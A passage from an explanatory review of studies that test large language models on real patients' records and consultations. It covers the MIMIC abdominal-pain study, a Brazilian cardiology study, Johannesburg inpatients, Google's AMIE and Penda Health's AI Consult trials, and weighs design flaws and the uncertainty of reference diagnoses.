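An earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), used the MIMIC database to assemble the records of 2,400 people who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. All of them had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Four hospital doctors correctly diagnosed about 88% to 93% of a subset of 80 patients. Five models based on Meta's Llama 2 scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower on average, even when given all the necessary information.

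Three of the models also had to request examinations and tests themselves, and their accuracy fell by another 11 to 13 points.

| | All information supplied | Model requests information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Some of the failures were elementary. The researchers gave the models laboratory results with the normal range beside each one and asked whether the result was below, within or above it. The best model recognised 77% of the high results, and the worst recognised 24%.

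Llama 2 and its medical versions had matched ChatGPT on licensing-exam questions, so in this case good exam scores were a poor guide to performance on patients. These models date from 2023 and were not the strongest even then. The rules for using MIMIC forbade sending its data to outside companies, which ruled out GPT-4.

MIMIC's records come from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where o1 later outperformed two doctors, so a difference between hospitals can't explain why the newer model did so much better. The most likely reason is the model itself, but the tasks also differed. o1 could list five diagnoses and never had to ask for information, so its success doesn't show that newer models have overcome the difficulty with gathering it. Ling's test of GPT-5.5 on written cases suggests that they still hadn't by October 2026.

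A Brazilian study also reports weak results, but its design explains much of them. Mialarett, Bezerra and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT in Public Cardiovascular Healthcare*, took 100 records from a public heart clinic and gave ChatGPT-3.5 each patient's age, sex, risk factors and main complaint. ChatGPT's single diagnosis agreed fully with the doctor's in 43 cases and partly in 15. The 95% confidence interval for full agreement is about 34% to 53%.

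The team had started with 168 records and dropped 68 that contained too little information. Depending on how ChatGPT would have done on those, its agreement on the full set could have been anywhere from 26% to 66%. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the chart's wording exactly, and the researchers acknowledge that small changes in terminology would have made some of the partial matches correct. They also describe ChatGPT's performance as close to chance at times, presumably because it was right about as often as it was wrong, but a program that picked heart conditions at random would agree with the chart far less than 43% of the time.

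Five other systems, including ChatGPT Health and a version of Gemini Pro, did worse on the same prompts. Between 31% and 40% of their answers were at least partly correct, compared with 58% for ChatGPT-3.5. In most other comparisons, newer models did better than older ones. The published percentages can't show whether the newer systems are worse at heart disease or whether a rule that demands the chart's wording penalises them more.

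### Inpatients in Johannesburg

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models in late 2025 on the records of patients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received each patient's notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Pairs of specialists worked out the correct diagnoses for 300 patients. Three language models then scored the tested models' answers and the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses from the patient's stay, each from 1 to 5, against the specialists' diagnosis.

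For diagnosis, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36, the weakest model 2.91 and the ward doctors 2.72. These overall averages are hard to interpret because the researchers picked 161 of the patients for strong disagreement between the models and the ward doctors. They chose the other 139 mostly at random, and every model also scored higher than the doctors on those patients (3.06 to 3.45, against 2.88).

The ward doctors worked under time pressure and did not know that anyone would grade their notes, whereas the models and the specialists had a complete file, assembled afterwards. Bassett's team also left out patients who lacked an essential test, such as those with suspected pneumonia but no chest X-ray, although an overstretched hospital has to diagnose those patients too.

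The two Claude models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of the patients, because they accepted at most 100 images per request and a single CT scan can contain more than that. Bassett and colleagues averaged each model's results over the patients it had diagnosed. They also compared all ten models on the 195 patients whom every model had diagnosed, and the results changed little.

That check shows that the Claude models had not gained an advantage by skipping hard cases, but a hospital would still need an answer for every patient. If each missing answer had received the lowest mark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average for diagnosis would have fallen from 3.24 to about 2.47, below the ward's 2.72, while GPT-5.1's would have fallen only to about 3.27. Splitting the scans into smaller batches might prevent missing answers, but the study did not test this.

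### A chatbot that questioned patients before their appointment

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed patients itself, whereas in all these record studies someone else had already talked to the patient. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. A doctor watched each chat and could stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. Before each appointment, the clinician, who was not always the patient's regular doctor, received the transcript.

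Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' charts and decided on the final diagnoses. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses contained the right one, or something very close, for 88 patients (90%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 94%). Its first suggestion was right for 55 patients (56%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 66%).

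Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients. They rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and better value for money than AMIE's. The clinicians could examine the patients, and many had read AMIE's transcripts, so the two sets of opinions were not independent.

Patients had to speak English, have a single complaint and own a computer, and the team excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Those who took part tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Halfway through, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays, so the 90% figure combines results from two models.

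### Why the right answer is less certain

Unlike the NEJM conferences, studies in ordinary care include patients who recover before anyone finds out what was wrong. The farmer with brucellosis might get better on antibiotics that his doctor prescribed for a different infection, and the doctor would then record that infection in his chart. If a model answered "brucellosis", the study would count that correct answer as an error.

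Errors in the reference diagnosis can move a score in either direction. Suppose the chart is wrong for 10% of patients and a model is truly right for 80%. If the model is right about all the patients whose charts are wrong, it will score 70%. If it makes the same mistakes as the charts, it will score 90%.

The AMIE study shows how the second kind of error could arise. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for them than for the other 46. Those 52 patients may have had complaints that were easier to diagnose. But the clinicians had also received AMIE's suggestions before making the diagnosis. If a clinician accepted a wrong suggestion and the patient recovered anyway, the study would count that suggestion as correct.

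The Johannesburg researchers checked the specialists' diagnoses, which served as the reference, by asking the hospital's most senior panels to rediagnose the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialists. Measured against the senior panels' diagnoses, the original specialists averaged 2.57 out of 5 and the ten models 2.93. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore probably the specialists' errors. However, the senior panels could see the models' answers, which may have influenced them, and the 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 280 because they were chosen for extreme disagreement.

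*AI Consilium* cites research on patients who sought a second expert opinion, in which it was not always possible to tell which opinion had been more accurate. Hager's team largely avoided this problem by choosing four diseases that standard tests can tell apart. As a result, all the patients in the study had one of those four diseases, whereas every emergency department also sees patients with other conditions.

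### Whether patients in Kenya got better

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring what happens to the patients. The largest studies of this kind come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

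An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, much as doctors did in the trials with written cases. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18.

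The reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Some of that drop may have come from clinicians asking the same questions but recording them more fully. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

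A randomised trial of the tool followed, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, the trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The medical reference service epocrates reports that it enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Reviewers who did not know which group a clinician belonged to again found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

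The trial had so few treatment failures that it could have missed a worthwhile benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points in the tool's favour to 0.8 against it, and is somewhat wider after allowing for each clinician treating many patients. If the tool cut treatment failures by 16%, as it cut diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%. Detecting that fall with the usual 80% power would take about 28,000 patients per group.

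Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who found a heart murmur in an infant while using AI Consult. She said that without the tool she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

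### How the results compare with those on published cases

Three groups of models have results on both published material and real patients.

| | Published material | Real patients | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 models | Level with ChatGPT on exam questions | 16 to 25 points below doctors | Exam questions offer options; the records did not |
| o1-preview and o1 | Exact or very close diagnosis in 89% of 70 conferences | 67% at triage, 82% at admission | Less information at triage; at most five diagnoses |
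| AMIE | Right diagnosis in the first ten for 59% of 302 conferences | Right or very close in the first seven for 90% of 98 patients | Newer underlying model; more lenient marking; commoner illnesses |

Some scores were higher for real patients than for published cases and others were lower, so no fixed adjustment converts a score on published cases into one for patients. Much of this is probably because real patients arrive with less information but mostly have less puzzling illnesses. When o3 received only the first event of each NEJM conference, it listed the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. The older o1 had similarly little information about patients at triage, but reached 67% under a somewhat more lenient standard.

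Comparisons with doctors carried over to real patients better than the scores did. o1-preview had outperformed doctors on the NEJM conferences, and o1 outperformed two doctors in the emergency department. Several findings about test conditions also recurred. Models did better as they received more information and worse when they had to request it. In Johannesburg, a technical error initially made the radiology reports unreadable. Correcting it raised most models' scores, even though they already had the scans. GPT-4V had likewise gained nothing from the images in the NEJM conferences once it had the text.

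Penda's clinical officers made better decisions with AI Consult, as doctors had with a chatbot in most of the trials on written cases, but the randomised trial did not detect an improvement in patients' health. The trials on written cases could not have predicted that result, because invented patients have no health outcomes to measure.
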